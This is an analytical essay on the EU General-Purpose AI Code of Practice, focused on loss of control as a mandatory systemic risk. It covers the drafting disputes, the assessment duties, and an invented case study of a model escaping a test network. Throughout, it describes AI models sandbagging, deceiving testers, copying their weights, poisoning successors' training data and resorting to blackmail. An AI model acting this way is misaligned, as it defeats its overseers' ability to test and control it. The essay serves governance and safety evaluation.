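**Assessment by providers.** The drafters required only that methods of assessment "exist or can reasonably be developed", and they accepted that in select cases a provider might be able to assess a risk but not reduce it. Loss of control easily meets this requirement where the ability to do AI research is concerned. METR's template lists three public benchmarks: RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts at AI research; MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering; and PaperBench, which tests whether an AI can replicate published research.

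Deception is much harder to assess because a model may underperform on purpose, and METR's template includes this scenario. METR also acknowledges that methods for building a "safety case", a structured argument that a model is safe enough, are limited, especially for misaligned AI. Tests for other risks are uncertain too. For cyber offence and CBRN, METR warns that benchmark scores do not clearly show how much real-world harm a model could cause.

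**Established practice.** This criterion required only that existing work had shown that "aspects" of a risk could be assessed. Loss of control meets it too, because RE-Bench and MLE-bench both came out in autumn 2024, before the second draft. However, these benchmarks measure only one part of the risk, and neither tests whether a model would resist being shut down.

Loss of control therefore met all three practical tests, but these tests cannot explain the final list. Discrimination would have passed them at least as easily, since Recital 110 names it and researchers had been measuring bias in AI models for years, but the drafters took it off the required list. The legal test, that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, was probably more important. CDT attributes the removal of rights-related risks to a narrow reading of this requirement. Loss of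 control fits a narrow reading well because a model generally needs advanced abilities to copy itself or deceive its testers, whereas much weaker models can discriminate.

MediaLaws noted that signatories to the second draft would "commit to treating" some risks as systemic but only "commit to considering" others, and found the effect of the distinction unclear. The third draft made it clearer. According to CDT, a provider would select a risk from the second list for further assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters had already settled that question for loss of control by putting it on the required list, so a provider could not avoid the assessment by arguing that the risk was speculative.

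### Whether the list belonged in the Code at all

In a box in the second draft, the AI Office accepted that the AI Act expects codes of practice to help identify the types of systemic risk. But it suggested that the lists of risks and some of the criteria "might ultimately be better placed in related AI Office guidelines". Its reason was that the meaning of systemic risk is fundamental to the Act and "must be interpreted and implemented in a uniform manner across all providers", including those that do not sign the code.

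This was a reasonable concern, because a list in the Code does not directly apply to a company that refuses to sign. Guidelines would not have created new duties either, but they would have shown every provider how the regulator understood Article 55. That would have made it harder for a company that had not signed to argue that loss of control was not a systemic risk.

The list of systemic risks stayed in the Code, so companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, have made no commitment to treat loss of control as one. When the European Commission described its planned guidelines in March 2025, it expected them to cover topics such as who counts as a provider, when a model is on the market and how the open-source exemption works, but it did not mention a list of systemic risks.

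## Who objected to the list of four risks, and how strong are the objections?

Most critics of the four-risk list objected to what it left out or to the work it would create. Only Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, seems to have argued in public that loss of control did not belong on the list. Rights groups and the legislators who had negotiated the AI Act wanted discrimination, privacy and child protection to have the same status as loss of control. Industry associations complained about cost and legal uncertainty. Safety researchers mostly welcomed the list but worried about which models it would apply to.

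### Is loss of control too speculative?

Hugging Face first objected in December 2024, when its comments on the first draft called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". A threat model explains how a harm would come about, including what the AI does, what fails to stop it and who suffers. The complaint about the definition was fair at the time, because the first draft described loss of control in only a single short phrase.

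Hugging Face also thought the list focused on the wrong kinds of risk. It expected most large-scale harm to come unintentionally, from firms putting immature AI into important services. Faulty AI-written code might cause a worldwide computer outage like the one the security firm CrowdStrike caused in 2024. A model that summarises people's histories for a benefits office might get many of them wrong. Hugging Face argued that there was far more evidence for such dangers, and that developers could reduce them through design choices and honest documentation. It proposed three other groups of risk: AI failures in critical settings, information-security problems that grow with the scale of use, and abuse that AI makes possible on a much larger scale.

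Hugging Face also objected to listing automated AI research as a separate risk. It wrote that this was not a risk in itself but could at most contribute to other risks. A week later the drafters published a second draft that folded the item into loss of control, so on this point Hugging Face got roughly what it wanted, whether or not its comments were the reason.

Hugging Face suspected that the largest developers had strongly influenced the list. Several of them had already published safety policies on the same topics, and drafters seeking consensus would naturally turn to risks that companies were willing to discuss. The drawback was that a few firms had chosen, framed and measured the risks without outside scrutiny.

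The third draft, in March 2025, described loss of control much more fully, but Hugging Face still objected. It called the risk "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard, and dismissed the research the drafters had cited. It said most of this research came from companies that profit when their models look powerful. It also said the researchers described the models in human terms and disclosed too little about them, especially about their training data.

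Hugging Face's most practical argument was that a company cannot show it has assessed loss of control properly if scientists don't agree on how it would happen or how to test for it. A large developer can still run some loosely related tests and write them up, but a small developer that depends on shared, published methods would have none to use. At a minimum, Hugging Face wanted the drafters to move loss of control, CBRN and manipulation to the optional list until the Code's next review, two years later.

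The drafters offered a partial threat model. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains a sample risk tier for loss of control, in which a model sabotages future models by poisoning their training data and planting back doors in the code that runs them. The drafters said the sample only illustrated the structure of a tier and that they did not endorse its content, but it is a fairly specific account of how control could fail. The final Code requires each signatory to develop its own scenarios. Companies therefore largely have to invent their own threat models, and two signatories could assess quite different things under the same heading.

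The drafters' best answer to the charge of speculation is the precautionary principle, under which thin evidence is a reason to investigate a severe risk. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, made a related argument in the talk *EU CoP's Security Focus*, saying that the systems that need securing are those of the next one to three years, which will be much more capable than today's. But precaution alone would justify listing almost any imagined disaster, so there also has to be some sign that the danger is getting closer. In 2026, the International AI Safety Report found that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. This is a warning sign and not itself a loss of control, but it makes the science-fiction label hard to defend. Under Hugging Face's proposal, assessing the risk would have stayed optional until about 2027.

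The criticism of the research is partly right. AI companies have a commercial interest in appearing to be at the frontier, and outsiders cannot fully check results from a model whose training data is secret. But a company is unlikely to promote its own model with an experiment in which the model resorts to blackmail, and a commercial interest in the result does not show that it is wrong.

Hugging Face was also largely right about where the list came from. According to an explainer that accompanied the third draft, quoted in the open letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (March 2025), the aim was to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a framework that many companies already had. But the drafters did not simply copy the companies' policies. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback during the consultation, found in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025)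 that no company's policy covered all four risks comprehensively. Anthropic's left out manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control.

The argument about proof remains the strongest. The drafters had replied that only 5 to 15 companies would face these duties. Hugging Face answered that small teams were increasingly matching the best models by building on open ones, and that "proportionate" in the third draft mostly meant proportionate to the size of the risk, not the size of the company. The final Code lets smaller firms submit less detailed reports, and the AI Office may help them with some of the monitoring. But they must still assess loss of control, and there is still no agreed test for much of it.

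The Code deals with this by accepting rough estimates, including a simple rating such as "moderate" or "critical". That makes the duty manageable for a small company, but it also makes it easier for a large one to meet the duty with the loosely related tests that Hugging Face had warned about.

### Why should rights risks be optional?

The other main dispute began with the third draft, which moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the optional one. The optional list also covered threats to privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes, as well as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent. The move mattered because, as CDT pointed out, a company had to define the level at which each compulsory risk became unacceptable, but not for each optional one.

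Critics objected quickly because comments closed on 30 March. CDT published its critique on 18 March. A week later, negotiators of the AI Act from several parties wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. They included the MEP who had led the European Parliament's work on the law and a representative of the Spanish government, which had chaired the member states' side of the talks. The groups behind *Civil society's urgent warning*, including ARTICLE 19, Avaaz, the children's charity 5Rights and CDT's European office, then sent Virkkunen their own letter. On 28 March, *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) made the same case to a wider audience. Caroli had helped write the Act as a parliamentary adviser.

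None of these groups asked the drafters to drop loss of control. They mentioned it mainly to contrast it with the rights risks that were left out. The joint letter warned that including risks "such as loss of control" while omitting rights risks could mislead companies about their legal duties. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues stressed that the harms they meant were "already happening today" and were not long-term existential risks. Image generators were producing fake nude pictures of real people, including children, and chatbots had produced false, defamatory claims about named individuals.

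#### The legal argument about reach

The dispute was about two phrases in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. A risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, but its impact can be significant "due to their reach". The drafters emphasized the first phrase and counted a risk as systemic only if it came from abilities found in the most advanced models.

Their critics emphasised how widely a model is used. CDT argued that the Act already uses a threshold to pick out the models that matter, and that asking whether each risk from those models also comes from advanced abilities adds a second test the legislators did not intend. The Act itself recognises that systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A slight bias in a model that thousands of employers use to sort job applications can do more damage than a severe bias in a model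 that hardly anyone uses. According to the joint letter, the Act's negotiators took the same view and saw no need to narrow the risks further by severity.

CDT cited other parts of the Act to support its objection. Companies must report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Commission may also write its own rules if technical standards don't adequately address those rights. CDT argued that it would be odd if neglecting rights were a good reason to reject a standard but acceptable in the Code.

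Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave a good test case in R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Based on DeepSeek's statements, training R1 took too little computing power for the rules to cover it automatically. The Commission could still designate it, for instance because of its number of users. If DeepSeek then signed the Code, it would have to assess loss of control but could ignore the bias and disinformation that researchers had already found in R1. Yet those risks would be serious because of R1's reach, which is also why the Commission would have designated it.

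This is a strong argument about how the law should work, but the Act's wording favours the drafters. Hacker and colleagues read the definition as a set of separate conditions, all of which a risk must meet. Reach can help show that a risk has a significant impact, but the risk must also be specific to advanced capabilities. The Commission's guidelines make a similar assumption. Hacker and colleagues criticise the Act's link to the most advanced models as a conceptual error. The negotiators' letter is good evidence of what they meant to achieve, but it cannot change the text they adopted.

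CDT had a second argument that works even on the narrow reading. It cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it. If a bias gets worse as models become more capable, it is arguably specific to advanced capabilities in the same sense as a growing ability to deceive. Evidence about one dialect does not show that discrimination in general gets worse with scale, but the drafters accepted incomplete evidence for loss of control and could have done the same here.

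#### Whether other laws fill the gap

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* said that other parts of the AI Act, and EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, were better suited to addressing the optional risks, though it did not deny that those risks were serious. The reasoning was that discrimination usually happens in a particular product, such as a recruitment tool, and that the product's maker is best placed to prevent it.

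CDT went through these laws one by one and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's rules for high-risk products cover only some uses. They also require a product's maker to manage only those risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by giving users technical information. It may be unable to do much about a bias in the underlying model.
- The General Data Protection Regulation applies to some models and not others, and regulators decide case by case.
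- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Many AI developers don't run one.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to a short list of dominant companies and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

Gaia Marcus directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that also signed the joint letter. She argued for acting at the level of the model by comparing it to a car engine. Regulators set safety standards for an engine and do not separately certify every car built around it. Likewise, fixing a bias once in the model is cheaper and more reliable than leaving thousands of customers to find it.

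CDT's criticism of the other laws is convincing, but the drafters' argument helps explain why they treated loss of control differently. A person whom an AI recruitment tool rejects unfairly can at least turn to discrimination and data protection law, even if the protection is patchy. No comparable law obviously covers a model that evades its developer's supervision, so omitting loss of control from the Code would have left a larger gap in protection.

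Corporate pressure may also have shortened the list. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that at a workshop for civil society groups in March 2025, one participant spoke of the need to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. They concluded that the drafters were giving in to corporate pressure. Such pressure does not explain why loss of control stayed on the list, unless companies minded it less than the other risks.

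### Did industry object to loss of control?

No trade association or large AI developer appears to have publicly criticized the loss-of-control item. Those that complained about the Code objected to other parts of it.

Kroet's *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* reports how two lobby groups responded to the third draft. CCIA, which represents large technology companies, objected to "burdensome external risk assessments" and to the copyright and transparency duties, which it said would threaten trade secrets. DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, thought the draft had improved somewhat but still went beyond the AI Act, for example by requiring outside experts to assess a model before and after release. Twelve European digital associations complained in an open letter that the draft's reporting duties were too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's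 *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. AI Frontiers reported that 46 chief executives asked the EU, shortly before the final text came out, to postpone the duties for general-purpose models by two years.

The drafters did not publish the survey replies, so some companies may have criticised the item privately. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters explained that they had changed the name "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control" because stakeholders found the original clearer. This suggests that at least some commenters were trying to improve the item.

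On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the final Code, Meta explained why it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". According to *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), he said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers, contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and would hold back both the release of advanced models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them. Kaplan did not mention loss of control or any of the other three risks.

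Including loss of control would have meant extra work for Meta, whose own safety policy did not cover it. There is no direct evidence that this was an unstated reason for Meta's refusal to sign the code. xAI accepted the safety chapter, with all four risks, but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, which suggests that the risk list was not the main obstacle for every reluctant company.

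The claim that the Code goes beyond the Act is stronger against some measures than others. DOT Europe's objection to outside assessors was reasonable, because Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models but does not require independent evaluation. The claim is weak against the list of risks, because Article 56 expressly provides for codes to help identify systemic risks, and the Act's recitals mention problems of control and alignment. Meta could reasonably object to how much the Code requires companies to do about loss of control, but it has little basis for objecting to the Code naming it.

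The complaints about burden are harder to judge because the companies did not publish cost figures. The drafters also listened to industry more than the complaints suggest. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a paper from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, cites a finding by the lobbying monitor Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had privileged access to the Commission through meetings and dedicated workshops. In the third draft, the drafters dropped a requirement that companies define their risk tiers on a common scale. This made the companies' work easier but also made it harder to compare how strictly they treat loss of control.

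### Who wanted the item kept or strengthened?

Safety researchers generally supported the list. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker called the Code's lists of dangerous capabilities and propensities the best they had seen. The speaker also stressed that companies must manage the four named risks by default. Papadatos called the list a significant improvement, given the gaps in the companies' own policies.

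In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the nine experts who wrote the safety chapter called it the best framework of its kind in the world, though they acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They were assessing their own work, so they could hardly be neutral. Critics could fairly ask whether the list reflected Bengio's concerns in particular, since he chaired one of the groups drafting the rules while publicly warning about AI systems that seek power and try to preserve themselves. But he was one of several chairs, the concern was already in the Act's recitals, and the Commission had chosen the experts partly for their knowledge of such risks.

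The supporters' main criticism was that the item might not apply where it was most needed. Papadatos warned in AI Frontiers that the Code does not cover models that companies use only internally, for instance to do AI research. He called this a crucial gap because he saw such models as a significant source of loss-of-control risk. Torchio and Goodger were worried about timing. Companies don't have to give the AI Office their full reports until they release a model, and by then a dangerous new ability may already have caused trouble, so they wanted companies to share interim reports earlier.

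This criticism is more damaging to the Code than the charge that the risk is speculative. If loss of control is plausible enough to name, it could happen while a company is still testing a model, and a rule that takes full effect only at release would miss some of the most important cases. The drafters had limited power to fix this because the AI Act regulates products on the EU market.

### The compromise in the final text

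The final Code keeps the four named risks but replaces the third draft's optional list of other risks with five broad types taken from the Act: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. Every signatory must look for risks of all five types that its model might pose, and must draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and democratic processes. Some of the examples, such as public mental health and the concentration of power, were not on the optional list.

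| | Four named risks, including loss of control | Other risks, such as discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Third draft | The company assesses them for every covered model | The company assesses them if they are foreseeable and specific to advanced capabilities |
| Final Code | The company assesses them for every covered model | The company searches for them in every case, and assesses those it finds to be systemic |
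| Who decides whether the risk is systemic | The drafters, in advance | The company, after its search |
| How the company judges what is acceptable | Risk tiers based on what the model can do | Risk tiers, or other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk |

Torchio and Goodger welcomed the change but overstated it when they wrote that the final version "does not distinguish between systemic risks". Appendix 1.4 still singles out four of them. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, more accurately says that companies must always assess the four specified risks and must also look for others. Torchio and Goodger also wanted a future version to add discrimination to the appendix, which would be unnecessary if the Code treated all risks alike.

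The result was a partial victory for civil society. A company must now look at rights risks before dismissing them, and it must document its search in a report to the AI Office, which can question a careless one. In two smaller concessions, the drafters added reach to the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk, and the ability to cause serious and persistent violations of fundamental rights to the list of dangerous capabilities.

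But the drafters did not accept the legal argument about reach. The Code still treats being specific to advanced capabilities as an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk, and reach as only a "contributing" one. A company could find widespread discrimination by its model and still conclude that the risk is not systemic because older models discriminate just as much. Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies and the AI Office will give such risks much attention in practice, since the focus is clearly on the four named risks.

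Hugging Face got a clearer definition and a wider search for risks, which now covers two of its main concerns, major accidents and critical infrastructure. However, loss of control stayed on the compulsory list. Industry got more freedom in setting risk tiers. The general requirement for outside evaluators stayed despite the lobby groups' objections, but companies can avoid an external evaluation if a new model is similarly safe to one that already complies. Supporters of listing loss of control kept the item in full, but the compromise did not address models that companies use only internally.

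Torchio and Goodger judged the final Code "an acceptable compromise", which seems about right for the list of risks. The drafters had good legal and practical reasons to name loss of control, but weaker reasons to leave out discrimination. Those weaker reasons depend on a narrow definition in the Act that only the EU's legislators can change.

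## How must a provider assess the risk and decide whether to proceed?

Because the Code specifies loss of control in advance, signatories cannot decide that the risk does not apply to their model. Measure 4.1 also requires them to judge it using systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of risk based at least on what a model can do. The Code allows other tests only for risks other than the four it specifies, and only where tiers are unsuitable.

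A company can still conclude that its model poses very little risk of loss of control, but it must first write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and compare the results with its risk tiers. It must also explain its decision to the AI Office. It must complete these steps before the model goes on the market and revisit them whenever it has to update its report, though it can reuse earlier work that is still valid.

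### The Safety and Security Framework

A signatory writes its general rules in a Safety and Security Framework and then applies them to each model. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* explains that companies give their own documents of this kind names such as "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework".

Under Measure 1.1, the Framework must describe the company's tiers, justify them, and outline the safeguards each tier would require. The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, as long as the company states its assumptions. METR (2025) included a section for these forecasts when it revised its template for companies after the final Code came out.

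The Framework also sets "trigger points", such as a certain amount of training compute, at which the company runs quick, often automated tests. These tests are useful for assessing loss-of-control risk because a model could develop an ability such as self-replication halfway through training, months before the full assessment.

The company must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model meets the compute threshold, and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. At least once every 12 months after release, it must review whether the Framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it.

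Finally, the Framework describes who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. The Code presumes that a company has allocated these roles properly if, among other things, the senior manager who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. Otherwise, the person checking the loss-of-control assessment might also be in charge of the product whose release depends on it.

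### Scenarios and tests

For each risk, the company develops scenarios of how it might occur. Measure 2.2 leaves their number and level of detail to the company, provided they are "appropriate". For loss of control, one scenario might involve a coding agent that copies its own weights to an outside server, and another might involve a model that plants a flaw in its successor's training data. A company that considers only the first scenario is unlikely to build a test that would detect the second.

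The company then gathers information that does not depend on its own model. Measure 3.1 suggests sources such as research papers, incident databases, expert interviews, forecasts and checks of training data for tampering. The company must use this information when designing its tests. For example, if published research shows that similar models behave differently when they recognise a test, the company should allow for that in its own tests.

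Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of the model, including some open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted. Samwald and colleagues listed methods but made none compulsory, and their usefulness varies by risk. Human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model, suit CBRN and cyber offence. For loss of control, it makes more sense to test what the model can do and what it tries to do in a simulated company network. Researchers can also deliberately train "model organisms", which are models with a flaw such as a hidden goal, to study the flaw and check whether their tests would find it.

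The provider has to choose among safety benchmarks that the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) describes as still in development for the Code's four systemic risks.

### What counts as a good test

Appendix 3 sets three scientific standards for evaluations in the full assessment. Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test, with enough attempts and no software bug that lowers the score. External validity means that the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means that other researchers using the same data and code get consistent results.

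External validity is particularly difficult to show for loss of control, because no company can let a model escape as a test. The glossary suggests that a company can show it by documenting how its test environment differs from the real world, but documenting the differences doesn't remove them.

The company must also bring out the model's full abilities in testing, which the Code calls "elicitation". A model may fail a task because it lacks the right tools or because its safety training makes it refuse, and a low score would then be misleading. Testers can give the model more computing time, better software, improved prompts or extra training. At a minimum, they must get as much out of the model as the people who might misuse it in the company's scenarios could, and they must match the conditions in which customers are likely to use it. The first minimum achieves little in a scenario with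 no attacker, so the second is more helpful for assessing loss of control. If customers will let the model work for days with a web browser and a cloud account, a ten-minute test without tools does not meet the second minimum.

Testers must also use methods that minimise the risk of the model deceiving them, for instance by "sandbagging", or underperforming on purpose. Sandbagging would distort the results of a loss-of-control test, as it would those of a chemical weapons test, but it would also be a finding, because deception is one of the listed sources of loss of control. A model that hides an ability well gets the same low score as a model that lacks it. Repeating the test won't distinguish the two, so the company needs other evidence, such as whether the score rises sharply after a little extra training.

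Appendix 3.4 calls for the evaluation team to have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activations, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards. Team members should have relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years' work in the field. Equivalent experience counts in a new field such as loss of control.

The team also needs enough time. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is an example rather than a strict minimum, but a company that allowed only a week would need a good reason.

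### Outside evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5, qualified external evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. They must be independent of the company in finances, operations and management, and free to reach their own conclusions. The company must give them adequate access, time and information, and it cannot store or analyse their test runs without permission. The AI Office held a workshop on what should count as qualified and independent, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

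A company may go ahead without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model. The second is when it has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone suitable. In the second case, it must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter more for loss of control than for cyber offence, because testing models for hidden goals, unlike security testing, is not an established profession.

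After a model is released, Measure 3.5 requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its written reasoning if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on data, safety and disclosure. They can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

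### Estimating the risk

Measure 3.3 requires the company to model the pathways from its scenarios to actual harm, because a test score does not show how likely harm is. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives an example. It starts with the losses that people want to avoid and identifies hazardous states that could lead to them. In one state, the AI works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and step in. In another, the system under evaluation can influence the tests, the monitoring tools or the training data. In a third, the setup has so many dependencies that nobody can safely shut the model down.

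None of these states requires a model with bad intentions, which is a strength of the method. A company that looks only at the model's behaviour might miss the dependencies.

Under Measure 3.4, the company then estimates the probability and severity of harm. It can express the estimate as a one-word rating, a pairing such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of percentages and euros, as long as the method is at least state of the art. For loss of control, precise figures would often be guesswork, but a verbal rating does not show the assumptions a regulator would most want to see.

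### Tiers and the decision

The company compares its findings with its risk tiers. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company therefore has to keep adding tiers as its models improve.

The final Code requires a company to explain how it uses its risk tiers to decide what is acceptable and why that method works. The company could decide, for instance, that a model in a high tier is acceptable as long as certain safeguards are in place. The third draft required companies to define a tier at which the risk would be unacceptable, but the final text does not, so passing a tier need not stop a release.

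Tiers must be based on capabilities, while propensities are an optional addition. This suits loss of control poorly, because several of its sources, including power-seeking and resistance to goal modification, are propensities. A tier based only on capabilities groups a model that has these propensities with an equally capable one that doesn't. There is a case for doing so, because new instructions or further training can change a model's behaviour, whereas its capabilities limit how much damage it can do. Still, a provider that ignored propensities would leave out much of what makes this risk different. The JRC proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, which would be a sensible approach here.

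The company must also add a safety margin to allow for abilities that improve after the tests, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that people or the model itself might get around. It then has to judge whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue developing, using or selling the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it must act before going any further. It can hold back the release, restrict who may use the model, or withdraw a model already on the market, as necessary. It also adds safeguards and then repeats the identification, the analysis and the decision.

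### The Model Report

The company explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. Its central part is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. I think this is one of the more useful requirements for loss of control, because the company has to state in advance what would change its conclusion.

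The report must include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also include any run that matters to understanding a risk, such as one in which the model tried to escape. The report must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model, and include any available reports from outside evaluators.

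Some other items relate directly to loss of control. The company must describe how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to use AI in developing the model further over the next six months. It must also report changes that affect how well safeguards work, such as the model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow.

The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers that the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can take up to 15 more business days, but it must send an interim report without delay. The interim report must give its reasons for proceeding and describe any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The model may therefore be in use before the AI Office sees the test results.

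After release, the company must update the report within a reasonable time if something seriously undermines the report's justification, such as a near miss or a better method of testing. If the company changes the model, for example by adding new tools, it must complete the new assessment and update the report before putting the change on the market.

The company must also update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

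### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Appendix 2 reduces the work for a model that adds no material risk compared with an earlier "safe reference model". The company makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for the reduction on CBRN risks but not on loss of control.

To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different scenario for the risk. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk. And the model must have no known difference from the reference model, for instance in its design or propensities, that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

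| Duty | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Scenarios, the company's own tests, tiers and a decision | Still apply |
| Model Report | Still applies, and must justify the comparison |
| Outside evaluation before release | Lapses for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Lapses for that risk |
| Six-monthly report updates | Lapse only if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
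| Publishing a summary of the Model Report | Lapses |

This saves a lot of duplicated work on small variants of the same model. But the test is weaker for loss of control than for some other risks. A low benchmark score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could, and a model can be less capable than its predecessor yet more likely to resist instructions. The third condition covers this difference only if the company knows about it, and the company is less likely to find out without outside evaluators.

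The choice of reference model is another weak point. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as one without having gone through the full assessment. The company must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, but this is a much weaker requirement. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out the duties it skipped.

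### An invented example

The company, model, dates and numbers in this example are made up. Tarnwick is developing Tarn-3, a model that will carry out long coding jobs for customers on Tarnwick's servers. In Tarnwick's main loss-of-control scenario, Tarn-3 copies its weights to an outside machine during an unattended job and keeps running where nobody can switch it off.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
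| 15 January 2027 | Tarnwick notifies the Commission that Tarn-3 will pass the compute threshold |
| 10 February | It approves its Framework, and sends it to the AI Office by 17 February |
| 15 February to 12 March | It advertises for outside evaluators and appoints one group |
| 7 June to 2 July | Tarnwick and the outside group test the finished model for 20 business days |
| 9 July | First decision: the risk is not acceptable |
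| 2 to 27 August | Second round of tests, with new safeguards |
| 3 September | Second decision: the risk is acceptable, with limits on use |
| 13 September | Release, with the Model Report |
| 13 March 2028 | Updated Model Report due |

Tarnwick bases its two tiers on how often the model can escape from a simulated network when testers tell it to:

- **Tier 1** starts at 1% of attempts. The model must run in an isolated environment that logs everything it does.
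- **Tier 2** starts at 20% of attempts. Tarnwick must also have a separate monitor that can stop a job, and must show that its safeguards work.

As a safety margin, Tarnwick treats a tier as reached at half its threshold, so the Tier 2 rules apply from 10%. It also requires the expected number of real escapes to stay below 0.1 a year, or one every ten years, even on pessimistic assumptions.

At first, Tarn-3 escapes in 4% of attempts. The outside group then gives it extra training on similar tasks, and the rate rises to 12%. That is still short of Tier 2 but above the margin, so the stricter rules apply. Without the extra training, Tarnwick would have treated the model as Tier 1.

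The testers also run 20,000 ordinary jobs to see whether Tarn-3 tries to escape without being told to, and it never does. As a rule of thumb, when an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, which here is 3/20,000, or 0.015%. Tarnwick plans to run a million unattended jobs a year, so there could be up to 150 escape attempts a year. If 12% succeeded, there would be 18 escapes.

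Tarnwick therefore postpones the release, builds the monitor and starts again with the scenarios. In the second round, an engineer notices that the monitor runs on an older Tarn model, which might share Tarn-3's flaws, so Tarnwick replaces it with a model from another company. With the new safeguards, testers see no escapes in 300 attempts. By the same rule, the true rate could still be 1%, which would mean 1.5 escapes a year, far fewer than 18 but still well above the limit.

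More tests could narrow the uncertainty, but Tarnwick chooses to restrict use. It offers unattended jobs only to approved customers and caps them at 40,000 a year. That cap could mean six attempts and 0.06 escapes a year, which is below the limit. Tarnwick rates the remaining risk as "unlikely" with "high" impact and releases the model on 13 September. If the full Model Report were not ready, Tarnwick could send an interim version and complete the report by 4 October, provided the AI Office agreed that it was acting in good faith.

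In November, Tarnwick launches a smaller model, Tarn-3 Lite. It scores lower than Tarn-3 on every relevant benchmark, the scenarios are the same, and Tarnwick knows of no difference that would increase the risk. Tarnwick can therefore skip outside evaluation for loss of control. In January 2028, Tarnwick wants to let Tarn-3 work unattended for a week at a time instead of an hour. This would materially change what the model's setting allows it to do, so Tarnwick must reassess the risk and update the report before offering the feature.

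### Who sets the standard?

Tarnwick chose nearly every number that mattered. The Code does not set the 20% threshold for Tier 2, the margin of half, or the limit of one escape in ten years, which many people would find alarmingly high. A competitor could set a stricter or looser limit and still have a Framework with all the required parts.

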